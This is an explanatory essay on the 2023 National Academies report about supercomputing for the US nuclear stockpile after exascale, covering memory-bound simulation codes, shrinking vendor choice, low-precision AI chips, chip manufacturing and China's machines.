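# The 2023 National Academies report on post-exascale computing for the National Nuclear Security Administration

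## The study, and why it expected computing needs to outgrow exascale machines

The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) is a study of the supercomputers that the United States uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for those weapons. Since the country stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, NNSA has relied on experiments and simulation to keep the weapons safe and reliable, an approach called stockpile stewardship. The Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program pays for the machines, the simulation codes, and the people who write them at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories.

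In 2022 the Department of Energy installed the first American exascale computer, a machine that can do at least a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second. It was for open science, and NNSA expected its own, El Capitan at Livermore, a year later. The study covered what should follow these machines over roughly the next twenty years.

### The mandate and the committee

Congress ordered the study in section 3172 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which required NNSA to commission it from the National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the government. The committee had to review what computing needs exascale machines would not meet over the next 20 years; which technologies might meet them, including quantum computing; how those technologies were likely to develop and what obstacles NNSA would face in using them; and whether American industry had the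 skilled people and microelectronics to supply what NNSA needed.

Kathy Yelick, a computer scientist and vice chancellor for research at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the twelve-member committee. Most members were specialists in high-performance computing or applied mathematics at universities and at laboratories outside the weapons program. Jack Dongarra had won the 2021 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Two members had run large parts of the program they were now studying. Dona Crawford had led computing at Livermore, and Charles McMillan had directed Los Alamos.

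The committee met seven times between November 2021 and June 2022 to take evidence. It heard from NNSA and its three laboratories, three of the Department of Energy's science laboratories, the White House science office, a market research firm, and experts on supercomputing in Japan, France and Asia more broadly. Six companies that make chips or computers also gave briefings: AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA. The list of briefers includes none of the big cloud companies, which is a little odd given how much weight the committee later placed on them.

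According to Yelick's slides for a June 2023 briefing on the National Academies study, NNSA "did not present a specific roadmap for evaluation". The committee therefore judged NNSA's general approach without a plan to review, and one of its main requests was that NNSA write one. The study's original design allowed for a classified annex, and the committee received classified briefings, but it decided that an annex would add nothing that affected its findings.

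According to the National Academies summary, the overarching finding was that "business-as-usual will not be adequate" and that growing demand, combined with problems in the technology and the market, called for a thorough re-examination of ASC's algorithms, software, system design, purchasing and staffing.

In Finding 1, the committee stated that demand for computing would keep growing and would exceed the planned upgrades across the laboratories, including El Capitan. Much of the report's argument depends on this premise, because if those upgrades were enough, a shrinking choice of suppliers would be little more than an inconvenience. The committee attributed the growth to new kinds of experiment that need simulation to interpret them, aging materials, possible new delivery systems, and the wish for tighter error estimates on existing assessments. It added a geopolitical reason, that leadership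 in computing is itself an element of deterrence.

### What the laboratories run

Most simulations at the weapons laboratories are modest. A small three-dimensional run takes between a day and two weeks on 10 to 100 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. The case for bigger machines is based on hero calculations, which are rare, very large simulations that occupy much of a machine for days to months. The laboratories run them when an important decision depends on the results. Los Alamos and Livermore gave the committee five past examples.

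| Laboratory and type of run | Nodes | Memory | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, moderate resolution, moderate fidelity | 2,400 of Trinity | 300–400 terabytes | 6 months |
| Los Alamos, high resolution, moderate fidelity | 4,990 of Trinity | 600 terabytes | 3–4 months |
| Livermore, moderate resolution, high fidelity | 288 of a smaller cluster (about 25%) | 20 terabytes | 1 month |
| Livermore, high resolution, moderate fidelity | 3,250 of Sierra (about 75%) | 104 terabytes | 5.8 days |
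| Livermore, very high resolution, moderate fidelity | 512 of Sierra (12%) | 32.8 terabytes | 2 months |

The runs that took six months on Trinity and 5.8 days on Sierra used different codes on different problems, and the laboratories warned that such figures are not comparable across codes. The thirtyfold gap therefore can't be read as the gain from a newer machine. In the last row, Livermore used an eighth of Sierra for two months, which suggests either that other users needed the rest or that more nodes would not have helped much.

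According to the committee, even the larger Los Alamos runs used approximations that experts there considered too coarse. Running them at the fidelity the experts wanted would take months or years and need 5 to 10 petabytes of memory, about 8 to 17 times the largest figure in the table. The committee expected such a run to exceed the memory of an exascale machine. Sandia estimated separately that its more detailed simulated flight tests need over 2 petabytes, and that fully simulating one millisecond of flight would take about three days on a 50-exaflop machine (one exaflop, the exascale rate, is 10^18 operations a second).

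### Why faster arithmetic does little for these runs

Supercomputers are usually rated by how fast they do arithmetic. For decades that rate was a fair guide to how quickly they would finish a job, but it no longer is for most of the laboratories' codes.

A simulation of this kind divides space into cells and advances them all through many short time steps. At each step, the processor fetches a cell's data from memory, does some arithmetic on it, and writes the result back. One Los Alamos fluid-flow code keeps 100 to 400 kilobytes of data per cell and performs about 33,000 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal part) per cell per step. If a step uses most of that data, the processor does at most a third of an operation for every byte it fetches, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

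Supercomputer hardware has become less suited to such codes. Los Alamos gave the committee a chart that averages the ten leading supercomputers of each year from 2010 to 2020. Over that decade, the arithmetic speed of a node rose 137-fold, while the rate at which a node could exchange data with the others rose only 6-fold. Memory size and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) also lagged behind arithmetic speed, because adding memory and bandwidth takes more money and electricity than adding arithmetic capacity.

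Another Los Alamos table, reproduced in the National Academies chapter on technology, indicates how little the arithmetic matters in five configurations of four codes. For Flag, a fluid-flow code, in its most flexible mode, the table lists 3.7% for double-precision floating-point operations (those on 64-bit numbers) and 96.3% for everything else, which includes loading data, working out where it sits in memory, and deciding which instruction comes next. The two entries add up to 100 for four of the configurations and 99 for the fifth, so they are best read as shares of the operations a code carries out.

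Take those shares as a stand-in for time. If a fraction *f* of a run is arithmetic, and the arithmetic becomes *s* times faster, the new running time as a fraction of the old is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.

With *f* = 0.037 and *s* infinitely large, this comes to 0.963. Infinitely fast arithmetic would save Flag about 4% of its running time, so a six-month run would finish about a week early. The stand-in is rough because processors overlap operations, and loading data from distant memory takes far longer than a multiplication. For a code like Flag, the true saving is therefore probably even smaller.

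The share of arithmetic varies by code, from 2.2% for Flag in a simpler mode to 26.2% for PartiSN, a Los Alamos code that tracks radiation. The committee identified PartiSN as the only code for which arithmetic speed may have been a bottleneck. Livermore's comparable codes do tens of operations for each byte they hold. A machine with faster arithmetic does help with this part of the workload. Several Livermore codes also run much faster on graphics processors, although memory still limits their speed more often than arithmetic does.

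Public benchmarks show the same pattern on El Capitan itself. The ranking of the world's fastest computers uses Linpack, a test that solves a dense system of equations and reuses each number many times after fetching it. A companion test, HPCG, solves a sparse system and has to fetch data from memory much more often. In the November results in TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), El Capitan scored 1,809 petaflops on Linpack and 17.4 on HPCG, a little under 1% as much. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that first topped the main ranking in 2020, had slipped to seventh on Linpack but came second on HPCG with 16 petaflops. Its designers had built its processor around their applications. El Capitan was less than a tenth faster on HPCG than this earlier-generation machine. HPCG is not a weapons code, but it resembles Flag much more than Linpack does.

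Faster memory should help where faster arithmetic does not, and tests at Los Alamos provide some evidence for this. In *Early Performance Results on 4th Gen Intel(R) Xeon (R) Scalable Processors*, Shipman, Swaminarayan and colleagues (2022) tested the chips for Crossroads, a new Los Alamos machine. These chips have high-bandwidth memory stacked close to the processor. On applications representative of the laboratory's work, a new node was 8.57 times as fast as one from the laboratory's earlier systems. The committee cited the result as a roughly eightfold cut in running time for Flag and a second code, with no change to the codes, and took it as a sign that hardware could suit NNSA's work much better than it did. Such a gain would cut a six-month run to about three weeks. But the older nodes used Broadwell, an earlier generation of Intel processor, so the processor changed along with the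 memory, and only part of the gain came from the memory.

### Why a larger machine does not shorten them either

For thirty years the laboratories' other option was to buy more processors. They used weak scaling, which means enlarging the problem in step with the machine so that each processor's share of the work stays the same. This worked very well for running larger problems. A machine eight times larger handles eight times as many cells, and each time step takes as long as before.

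The number of time steps limits how much a larger machine can help. Suppose a laboratory halves the width of its cells to see finer detail. In three dimensions, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. It also requires about twice as many steps, because a step that is too long for the cell size makes the calculation inaccurate or unstable. The total work therefore rises about 16-fold. Even if a machine eight times larger handles the extra cells with perfect efficiency, the simulation takes about twice as long, because the steps must run one after another.

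Making the cells *k* times finer multiplies the memory by *k*³ and the work by *k*⁴, so the run takes *k* times as long on a machine *k*³ times larger. In the committee's example, cells ten times finer require a thousand times the storage and ten times the running time, even with ideal scaling. A simulation that now takes several weeks would take about a year, which is too long to be useful.

Strong scaling, which means spreading a problem of fixed size over more processors, soon stops speeding up the calculation. Each processor has fewer cells to work on but must still swap boundary data with its neighbors at every step, and past a certain point the swapping takes longer than the computation. All three laboratories told the committee that this would be the limit on their future hero calculations.

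By the same arithmetic, halving the cell width of the 600-terabyte Los Alamos run would take it to 4.8 petabytes, close to the bottom of the 5-to-10-petabyte estimate. The laboratories are therefore asking for about one further doubling of resolution, or a somewhat smaller increase with more detail in each cell. Even this modest request already strains an exascale machine.

The committee wanted NNSA to measure progress by time to solution, so it declined to call the next machines "zettascale", the label for a thousandfold increase in arithmetic speed. It had in mind cutting a hero calculation from a year of machine time to days.

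### How far the demand case holds

Nearly all the figures above for memory and running time came from the ASC teams at the three laboratories, which would receive any new machines. NNSA also paid for the study, though Congress had instructed it to. When reviewers of the draft commented on the evidence, the committee went back to NNSA for written material on computing demand. The committee had little choice but to rely on the party with the most to gain, because nobody else has the data.

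The study had some safeguards against bias. Most committee members had no stake in the weapons program. The National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two, McMillan and Karen Willcox of the University of Texas, who both held paid seats on advisory boards at Los Alamos and Sandia, and said it could find nobody equally experienced without such ties. Eleven outside reviewers, including engineers at Google and NVIDIA, read the draft. They were not asked to endorse the conclusions, and the NVIDIA reviewer, William Dally, had earlier briefed the committee on his company's behalf. Reviewers in this role can catch bad reasoning more easily than they can establish whether a laboratory needs what it has asked for.

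The technical half of the argument hardly depends on the laboratories' word, since anyone can check the weak-scaling arithmetic and the HPCG scores are public. But outsiders have to take it on trust that the finer simulations are necessary, and the committee was vague on this point. *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, an early outside response in the trade publication The Next Platform, accepted the case for more computing and said the country was underinvesting in it. It also said the committee had carefully avoided specifying how much computing beyond one exaflop was needed. That is a fair comment on Finding 1, which gives no quantity, but the memory estimate and Sandia's 50-exaflop example appear elsewhere in the report.

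The vagueness arises because, as the committee wrote, the answer to "How much is enough?" depends on the purpose of the simulation. The committee also described the laboratories as having a "nearly unlimited set of computational problems". If so, demand will exceed any planned machine, and Finding 1 was almost certain to be true. It shows that NNSA would use more computing, but a further argument is needed to show that NNSA requires it.

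The laboratories tuned their codes to data from nuclear tests carried out before 1992, and the codes are reliable only near the conditions of those tests. Every replaced part, new manufacturing process and year of aging moves the weapons a little further from those conditions. The committee therefore expected that, without new tests, the laboratories would need more detailed simulations. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how much the weapons change. The committee acknowledged that recent assessments had found high confidence in the current stockpile, so the pressing need comes mostly from future changes. Congress and the president will decide how extensive those are.

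Better software might also meet some of the demand. The committee noted that, over the decades, better algorithms had sped up computation about as much as better hardware had. Later work at the laboratories fits that record. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025), the ASC program's newsletter, describes a new Los Alamos method of dividing work among processors that made some problems run up to four times as fast, and Sandia sampling methods that cut the computation needed for some uncertainty estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. A Sandia team also cut the time for system-level modeling on one program from six months to six weeks. Such gains make it harder to determine how large a machine is needed to get better answers, though they do not refute Finding 1.

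El Capitan started up in 2024, a year later than the committee had assumed. It first scored 1.742 exaflops on Linpack and later 1.809. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* gives its theoretical peak as 2.821 exaflops, well above both scores. El Capitan was the fastest computer in the world until June 2026, when TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) records that a Chinese machine, LineShine, entered the ranking at 2.198 exaflops. El Capitan was still second in November. LineShine also leads on HPCG, with 22 petaflops. That is again about 1% of its Linpack score, so the imbalance between arithmetic and memory is not limited to American designs.

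El Capitan has somewhat more memory than the committee feared it would. It has more than 44,000 processors, each with 128 gigabytes according to AMD's specification, for a total of about 5.6 petabytes. A run at the bottom of the 5-to-10-petabyte range would barely fit if it used the whole machine, and one at the top would not fit at all.

There is little public evidence about El Capitan's running times. The machine moved to classified work at the end of March 2025. NNSA reported in a newsletter that by August, Livermore had used it for the annual assessment of the stockpile, completing whole sets of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several single ones at high resolution, with "rapid turnaround". Estimating an uncertainty takes many runs with slightly different inputs. Such sets of three-dimensional runs are now practical at medium resolution, but the newsletter mentions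 only single runs at high resolution. This is roughly what the committee's reasoning would predict for a machine that is much larger and only somewhat better balanced. But the account comes from the program that bought the machine and gives no running times in hours, so outsiders cannot yet judge El Capitan by running time, the measure the committee thought most important.

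## Why the committee thought the market would stop serving NNSA

In Finding 2 the committee argued that NNSA would soon be unable to order a suitable machine whenever it needed one, because the computer industry was changing faster than the agency's way of buying from it. That would make the agency's growing demand for computing harder to meet. Some parts of the argument have held up much better than others. It covers the number of suppliers, the influence of AI and cloud customers on chip design, the location of chip factories, and China.

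### Too few companies to build the machines

A system integrator assembles processors, network, storage and software from various makers into a working supercomputer. When ASC began in the 1990s, several American companies did this at the highest level. By 2023 only Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) was left, according to *Disruptions to the Computing Technology Ecosystem for Stockpile Stewardship* (2023), the report's chapter on technology and markets. HPE had bought Cray. IBM, which had built several of ASC's machines, had largely moved to more profitable business. The committee feared that if the government kept restricting foreign vendors, a future competition would attract very few competent bidders, "perhaps zero or one".

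The committee also found that a single integrator was producing every American exascale system (Finding 2.2). That is accurate for the hardware, but Intel was the prime contractor for Aurora, the exascale machine at Argonne National Laboratory that runs on HPE's Cray platform, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The same announcement credits HPE with supplying six of the world's ten fastest machines.

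The committee attributed the loss of suppliers to bigger and safer markets elsewhere. The Next Platform also blamed the American laboratories. It estimated that they had paid half of list price or less for decades, and argued that their fixed-price contracts had driven IBM out of the field and pushed Cray and another maker, SGI, into takeovers by HPE. Its writer, replying to a reader, estimated that HPE made no profit on Frontier, the first American exascale machine. These are a trade journalist's estimates, without financial accounts to support them. But if they are roughly right, the government caused part of the shortage, and better terms might bring some bidders back.

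Contracts since then support the committee's fear for NNSA, but not for the Department of Energy as a whole. NNSA announced in October 2025 that Los Alamos had selected HPE and NVIDIA for its next two machines, Mission and Vision (NNSA 2025), and later confirmed that HPE would build both (NNSA 2026). HPE is also building Oak Ridge's next two machines, Discovery and Lux. In May 2025, however, the department chose Dell to build Doudna, the next main machine at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The Next Platform had guessed in 2023 that cloud companies might be the only alternative to HPE for that contract. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports NVIDIA's claim to have won seven of the department's supercomputer contracts. At Argonne, NVIDIA's partners include Oracle, a cloud company.

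The committee's warning of "zero" vendors was too pessimistic. HPE is still the only American company to have built an exascale machine for classified weapons work, and Dell's success at an open-science laboratory is only a hint that a rival might emerge. The committee's warning was also conditional. Bull, a French company, built Germany's exascale machine, and Fujitsu built Fugaku. NNSA has only one proven vendor partly because of American policy on foreign vendors.

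### A customer too small to steer chip design

The committee was more worried about the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They had begun designing their own processors, which they use in their data centers and do not sell. Venture capital was going to start-ups that made chips for machine learning. NNSA, meanwhile, bought one leading machine every five or six years. The committee concluded in Finding 2.4 that the cloud companies' investments did not match NNSA's requirements, and that the companies' scale gave them far more influence over technology and talent.

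The gap between NNSA's purchases and the commercial market has since become enormous. The Next Platform put the price of El Capitan at $600 million. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is about $108 billion from data centers in 13 weeks, or the price of El Capitan roughly every twelve hours. AMD supplied El Capitan's processors, and the machine's price covers much more than chips, but the comparison shows how little revenue a chip designer would lose if NNSA stopped buying.

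The supercomputer market also looks sluggish. Only 27 new systems entered the ranking of the 500 fastest in November 2026, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number on record "by a wide margin". Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked this to AI data centers absorbing new hardware. That is plausible, but the low count may also partly reflect a lack of interest in the list. The ranking includes only machines whose owners submit a Linpack benchmark result, and owners of AI data centers have little reason to run the benchmark.

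Some evidence suggests that NNSA still has some influence. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes NVIDIA's new Vera processor as the product of a long collaboration that included the laboratory. But it also advertises Vera as a chip for AI agents, so Los Alamos may well have got what it asked for because AI customers wanted something similar. That kind of influence is more fragile than being able to get something no other customer wants.

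### What short numbers mean for simulation

Precision is the clearest example of how NNSA's needs and the market's diverge. Most physics simulation uses double precision, whose 64-bit numbers keep about 16 significant decimal digits. A common 16-bit format keeps about three. In that format 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048, because the next number it can represent is 2,050. Neural networks tolerate this kind of error well, but a simulation that adds a small change to a large quantity at each of a million time steps could lose the change every time.

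Chip designers have a strong incentive to favor low-precision numbers because they need smaller circuits. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, which is 53 in double precision and 11 in the 16-bit format, so one double-precision multiplier takes up the space of about twenty 16-bit ones. The National Academies summary expressed "considerable uncertainty" about whether chips designed for low-precision numbers would be useful for NNSA's applications.

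The table traces what happened, using the June 2026 TOP500 results. The number of chips in each machine follows from its listed core count and the number of compute units per chip. Dividing the Linpack score by that number gives the double-precision speed each chip delivered. The last column gives the speedup on HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that does most of its arithmetic at lower precision.

| Chip and year of launch | Machine | Chips | Linpack teraflops per chip | Speedup with short numbers |
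|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100, 2020 | Leonardo | 13,824 | 17.4 | not in top ten |
| NVIDIA GH200, 2023 | JUPITER Booster | 23,536 | 42.5 | 7.9 |
| NVIDIA B200, 2024 | CHIE-4 | 4,088 | 33.1 | 24.4 |
| AMD MI250X, 2021 | Frontier | 38,416 | 35.2 | 8.4 |
| AMD MI300A, 2023 | El Capitan | 45,000 | 40.2 | 9.2 |

NVIDIA's double-precision speed more than doubled between the first two generations, then fell by about a fifth in the third, while speed per chip on the short-number test rose 2.4-fold. NVIDIA's specifications show a much steeper drop in double precision afterwards, from about 37 teraflops for the B200 to about 1.3 for the B300 of 2025. Rubin, the chip for Mission, returns to 33 teraflops, about the level of NVIDIA's 2022 product. AMD has maintained double-precision speed better and has announced a chip that is strong in it, the MI430X, for Oak Ridge's Discovery.

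Mathematicians have two main ways of getting accurate answers from short numbers. HPL-MxP uses one of them, iterative refinement. To solve a system of equations *Ax* = *b*, the machine first uses short numbers to find a rough answer *x* quickly. It then computes the remaining error *r* = *b* − *Ax* in double precision, quickly solves *Ad* = *r* for a correction *d*, and replaces *x* with *x* + *d*. A few rounds usually restore full accuracy, and nearly all the work is done in short numbers. The basic method fails if the matrix magnifies small errors too much. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is a magnification of around 2,000, which many physics problems exceed.

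The other way, the Ozaki scheme, emulates double precision itself. It cuts each 53-bit number into, say, eight pieces of 7 bits, multiplies the pieces on hardware made for AI, and adds up the results. Multiplying two such numbers gives 64 products, 28 of which are too small to affect the digits kept. The other 36 are necessary, so emulation is faster only where arithmetic on the short pieces is more than about 36 times faster than double precision. *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota, 2023) used the scheme to beat NVIDIA's own double-precision routine on consumer graphics cards, and sped up a simulation of a quantum circuit by up to 4.33 times without losing accuracy. Consumer cards have very little double-precision hardware, so NVIDIA's routine was easy to beat on them. NVIDIA now advertises up to 200 teraflops of emulated double precision for Rubin.

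That figure applies to matrix multiplication, which the weapons codes don't do much of. The National Academies table lists eight computing patterns common at Los Alamos. Arithmetic speed is among the bottlenecks for only three, and only two of those, dense linear algebra and machine learning, consist mainly of matrix multiplication. Emulation doesn't help when a code is limited by memory access.

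For the same reason, the fall in double precision has probably hurt NNSA less than the raw figures suggest. The Los Alamos fluid-flow code with 33,000 operations per cell does between 0.08 and 0.33 operations per byte. The B300 can read about 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so the code would need between 0.7 and 2.6 teraflops to keep up. The B200 has far more than that, but the B300's 1.3 teraflops falls in the middle of the range, so arithmetic could become a bottleneck again even for a code that does little of it. The committee's worry was therefore reasonable, but NNSA can use chips designed for AI as long as their makers keep a modest amount of double precision on them. AI models also need fast memory, so NNSA benefits from that part of the market's demand.

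### Factories abroad

NVIDIA and AMD design chips but do not manufacture them. They depend mainly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which took the lead in advanced manufacturing partly because Intel was slow to adopt extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features. Using a 2021 industry report, the committee said the United States made roughly 10% of the world's chips and a limited fraction of the most advanced ones. The share of advanced chips is the relevant one for a supercomputer, because the 10% also includes the cheap chips in cars and appliances.

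The committee said in Finding 2.1 that offshore vendors may face supply-chain risk. For NNSA, a war or blockade could cut off supply, or someone could tamper with a chip on its way to a classified machine. The committee gave no example of tampering, but it had a good example of the supply risk. During the recent chip shortage, the Department of Energy had invoked national security priorities to get parts for its exascale systems. Still, NNSA is less exposed than a carmaker because it buys a leading machine only every five or six years. An interruption would delay the next machine but leave the existing ones running.

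Congress had already responded with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It provided about $39 billion for factories, $2 billion for older types of chip used in cars and defense systems, and $13.2 billion for research and training. Companies that took the money had to accept limits on expanding their manufacturing in China.

Leading-edge production has since returned to the United States on a small scale. TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometer chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, and Intel began producing chips there with its most advanced process in 2025. The committee listed Venado, an existing Los Alamos machine, as using 4-nanometer chips. But Rubin uses a newer 3-nanometer process, which TSMC did not plan to run in Arizona before 2027. In 2025, AI chips made in Arizona also still went to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Mission is due in 2027, so it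 will almost certainly depend on Taiwan, though NNSA's next machine after that might not.

### China's machines and what anyone knew about them

The committee begins the National Academies chapter by saying there is "credible evidence" that China was the first country to deploy exascale systems, "targeting China's own national security interests". Seventeen pages later, it writes that China is "widely rumored" to have two such machines. The two phrases express different levels of confidence in much the same claim, and readers can't tell which one the committee held.

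The machines are OceanLight, the successor to the former record-holder Sunway TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, from China's National University of Defense Technology. Neither has appeared in the ranking. The best evidence for OceanLight is a series of papers describing codes run on it. They were submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for performance on real applications. The quantum-circuit simulation that won in 2021 reached 1.2 exaflops, but it used 32-bit numbers, and exascale is usually defined using 64-bit numbers. South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* quotes a co-founder of the ranking as saying, "We know they exist". ITIF's *A New Frontier*, a 2022 study from a Washington think tank, says only that China "may have had" two exascale machines in 2021.

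OceanLight's existence is beyond reasonable doubt, and it was probably the first exascale machine. The evidence for Tianhe-3 is weaker. The committee acknowledged that there was limited information on how China used its supercomputers. It cited a 1999 congressional report for the possibility that they help with nuclear weapons.

The committee also used the ranking to show China's rise. In June 2022 China had 35% of the listed machines and the United States had 25%, down from a historical average of 50%. Such counts were a poor measure of computing power even when China took part. On an earlier list reported by Data Center Dynamics, China's 186 systems totaled 445.3 petaflops and the 123 American systems totaled 856.8, so the average American machine was almost three times as fast. Around 2021, after the United States sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing organizations, China stopped submitting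 its best machines. Its older systems dropped off the list as faster ones arrived, and new Chinese systems did not replace them. insideHPC (2022) reported 162 Chinese systems in November 2022, down from 173. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) reported 30, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported 18 that November, against 163 for the United States. China's share fell from 35% to under 4%, even though it built the fastest listed machine during the same period.

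That machine, LineShine, is the strongest support so far for the committee's view of Chinese ability. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that it has 20,480 nodes with two processors each, and that each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory and up to 256 gigabytes of slower memory. With the maximum memory installed, it would have more than 10 petabytes, about twice as much as El Capitan and enough for the largest run Los Alamos described to the committee. But it uses about 42% more power than El Capitan.

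The committee stated that the chips in OceanLight and Tianhe-3, like those in American exascale systems, depended on factories in Taiwan. It gave no source, and the claim is doubtful for at least OceanLight, whose processor trade journalists attributed to SMIC, a manufacturer in mainland China. The claim is more likely to be true of Tianhe-3, because Phytium, which supplied processors for its prototype, was a customer of Taiwan's TSMC until the US government blacklisted Phytium in April 2021. Nobody has confirmed who made LineShine's chips. Tom's Hardware names SMIC as the obvious candidate because sanctions rule out TSMC, and reports that one research firm attributes the design to Huawei.

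### Simulation machines, AI data centers and deterrence

LineShine has no graphics processors or other accelerators, and switching to short numbers speeds it up only 3.6-fold. It came fourth on the test that uses short numbers, with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. Experts told Reuters for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) that the result might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its place in the AI race. China is well behind in that race. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

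American export controls help explain this split. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales to China of chips important for AI and supercomputing. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress is weighing stricter limits. These controls mostly limit how many chips a country can get. LineShine needed about 41,000 processors and draws 42 megawatts, while Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. A country short of advanced chips can still collect enough for one simulation machine, which may be all it needs for weapons work.

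Finding 1.4 calls computing leadership "an important element of deterrence". The committee's only argument for this is a page on geopolitics. It described new Russian and Chinese delivery systems and the decline of arms control, and reasoned that NNSA must be able to redesign weapons quickly. It also said that analysts need detailed simulations to understand foreign weapons, because they have no test data to calibrate simpler models. These are decent reasons for the United States to have a lot of computing power, but they would apply even if China had none, so they do not show that the United States needs more than China.

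An argument that leadership matters in itself would have to explain how relative computing power changes what an adversary believes. Perhaps rivals trust an untested arsenal to work because they respect the science behind it, and a visible lead in computing adds to that respect. The committee did not make this argument, and it would be hard to test. The Next Platform observed that India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons without being supercomputing powers, although building a weapon is a different task from maintaining an old one without tests. When LineShine took first place in June 2026, El Capitan could still run every simulation it had run the day before. If deterrence depends on those simulations, losing first place did not weaken it, and the committee asserted a need for first place in Finding 1.4 without arguing for it.

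## What the committee recommended, and the reasoning behind it

NNSA had given the committee no plan to review, so in Recommendation 1 the committee told NNSA to write a computing roadmap, have a "blue-ribbon panel" of experts review it within a year, and update it periodically. The roadmap should set out future needs for both open and classified problems and name NNSA's partners, including unconventional ones such as cloud companies. It should also identify the leaders in government and at the laboratories who would carry out a single strategy. In setting out its needs, NNSA would have to say how much computing is enough, a question the committee had left open in Finding 1.

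The roadmap also had to list the research that must come first and explain how its results would affect later steps, for example through go/no-go decisions, which set in advance what a project must achieve to continue. NNSA could fund a prototype chip and agree beforehand to drop it unless it ran the Flag code several times faster than the best commercial chip. Such rules matter because the committee wanted NNSA to try several expensive things at once, and a project that already has staff and contractors is hard to cancel.

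### Four ways to acquire a machine

The National Academies chapter on technology and markets describes four ways NNSA could obtain its future machines. The committee did not rank them.

| Way of acquiring machines | Advantage | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the current model and buy a leading machine every few years | Least change for the laboratories | Higher prices | One competent bidder or none, and late delivery |
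| Integrate machines at the laboratories | More control, building on system software the laboratories already write | Many more expert staff | The laboratories may fail to hire them |
| Work with a cloud vendor | Use of the vendor's own chip designers and engineers | No estimate | The vendor may have no interest in a niche market |
| Hire defense contractors | Many firms that can integrate very complex systems | Significantly higher than today | Little competition to hold costs down |

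Self-integration could range from the laboratories taking over all the software while an outside company assembles the hardware, to the laboratories doing everything, perhaps with custom chips. The committee cited Red Storm as a precedent, a Sandia machine whose design and deployment "arguably" followed some of this path. Defense contractors would usually work on cost-plus terms, with the government paying their costs plus a fee. They have no commercial market for supercomputers, so NNSA would have to pay for all of the development.

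Working with a cloud vendor is the only option in which other customers pay for much of the hardware design. The committee knew least about this option because it had received no briefing from a big cloud company.

The committee ruled out the public cloud, where customers rent shared machines by the hour. Yelick's slides for the National Academies list security, cost and a mismatch with the machines NNSA needs as the reasons. The cost objection comes from how busy the laboratories keep their computers. If renting costs *r* times as much per hour as owning, it saves money only for a customer who would use the machine less than 1/*r* of the time. If *r* is 3, a retailer that needs a machine for a quarter of the year would pay three-quarters of the cost of owning one, while a laboratory that uses it 90% of the time would pay 2.7 times the cost of owning.

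In a private cloud, the provider sets up equipment for a single customer. This solves most of the security problem, and the customer can negotiate the price and ask for a faster network. But one customer running the machine nearly all the time gives up the savings from sharing, so NNSA would have to benefit from the provider's designs and engineers instead.

### "Join them", "beat them" and better contracts

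Alongside these options, the committee told NNSA to pursue three strategies at the same time. "Join them" meant adopting AI and cloud hardware as "a mainstream approach", not just as insurance. NNSA would stop setting the specification and become one partner among others. It would develop algorithms to suit AI chips and reconsider which of its problems advanced computing could help with. The laboratories had made a similar change in the 1990s, when they moved from custom processors to large numbers of ordinary ones. According to the National Academies summary, that move required massive rewrites of the codes, and the next one would probably need a similar investment. The software would therefore be expensive for NNSA even if the hardware was cheap.

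"Beat them" meant designing chiplets for NNSA's own codes. Chiplets are small chips that manufacturers make separately and package together as one processor. Designers of custom processors used to have to supply a complete hardware and software environment and keep pace with mass-market chips that improved quickly every year, and many failed. With chiplets, NNSA could design only the custom part its codes need and buy the rest. Ordinary chips also improve more slowly now, so a custom part stays useful for longer.

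A chiplet would have to fetch scattered data more efficiently to help most of the codes, because memory access limits their speed and faster arithmetic alone would gain them almost nothing. But the committee noted that packaging chiplets together lengthens the connections between parts of a processor, which adds delay. It also called the challenge of designing specialized hardware and providing software for it "enormous".

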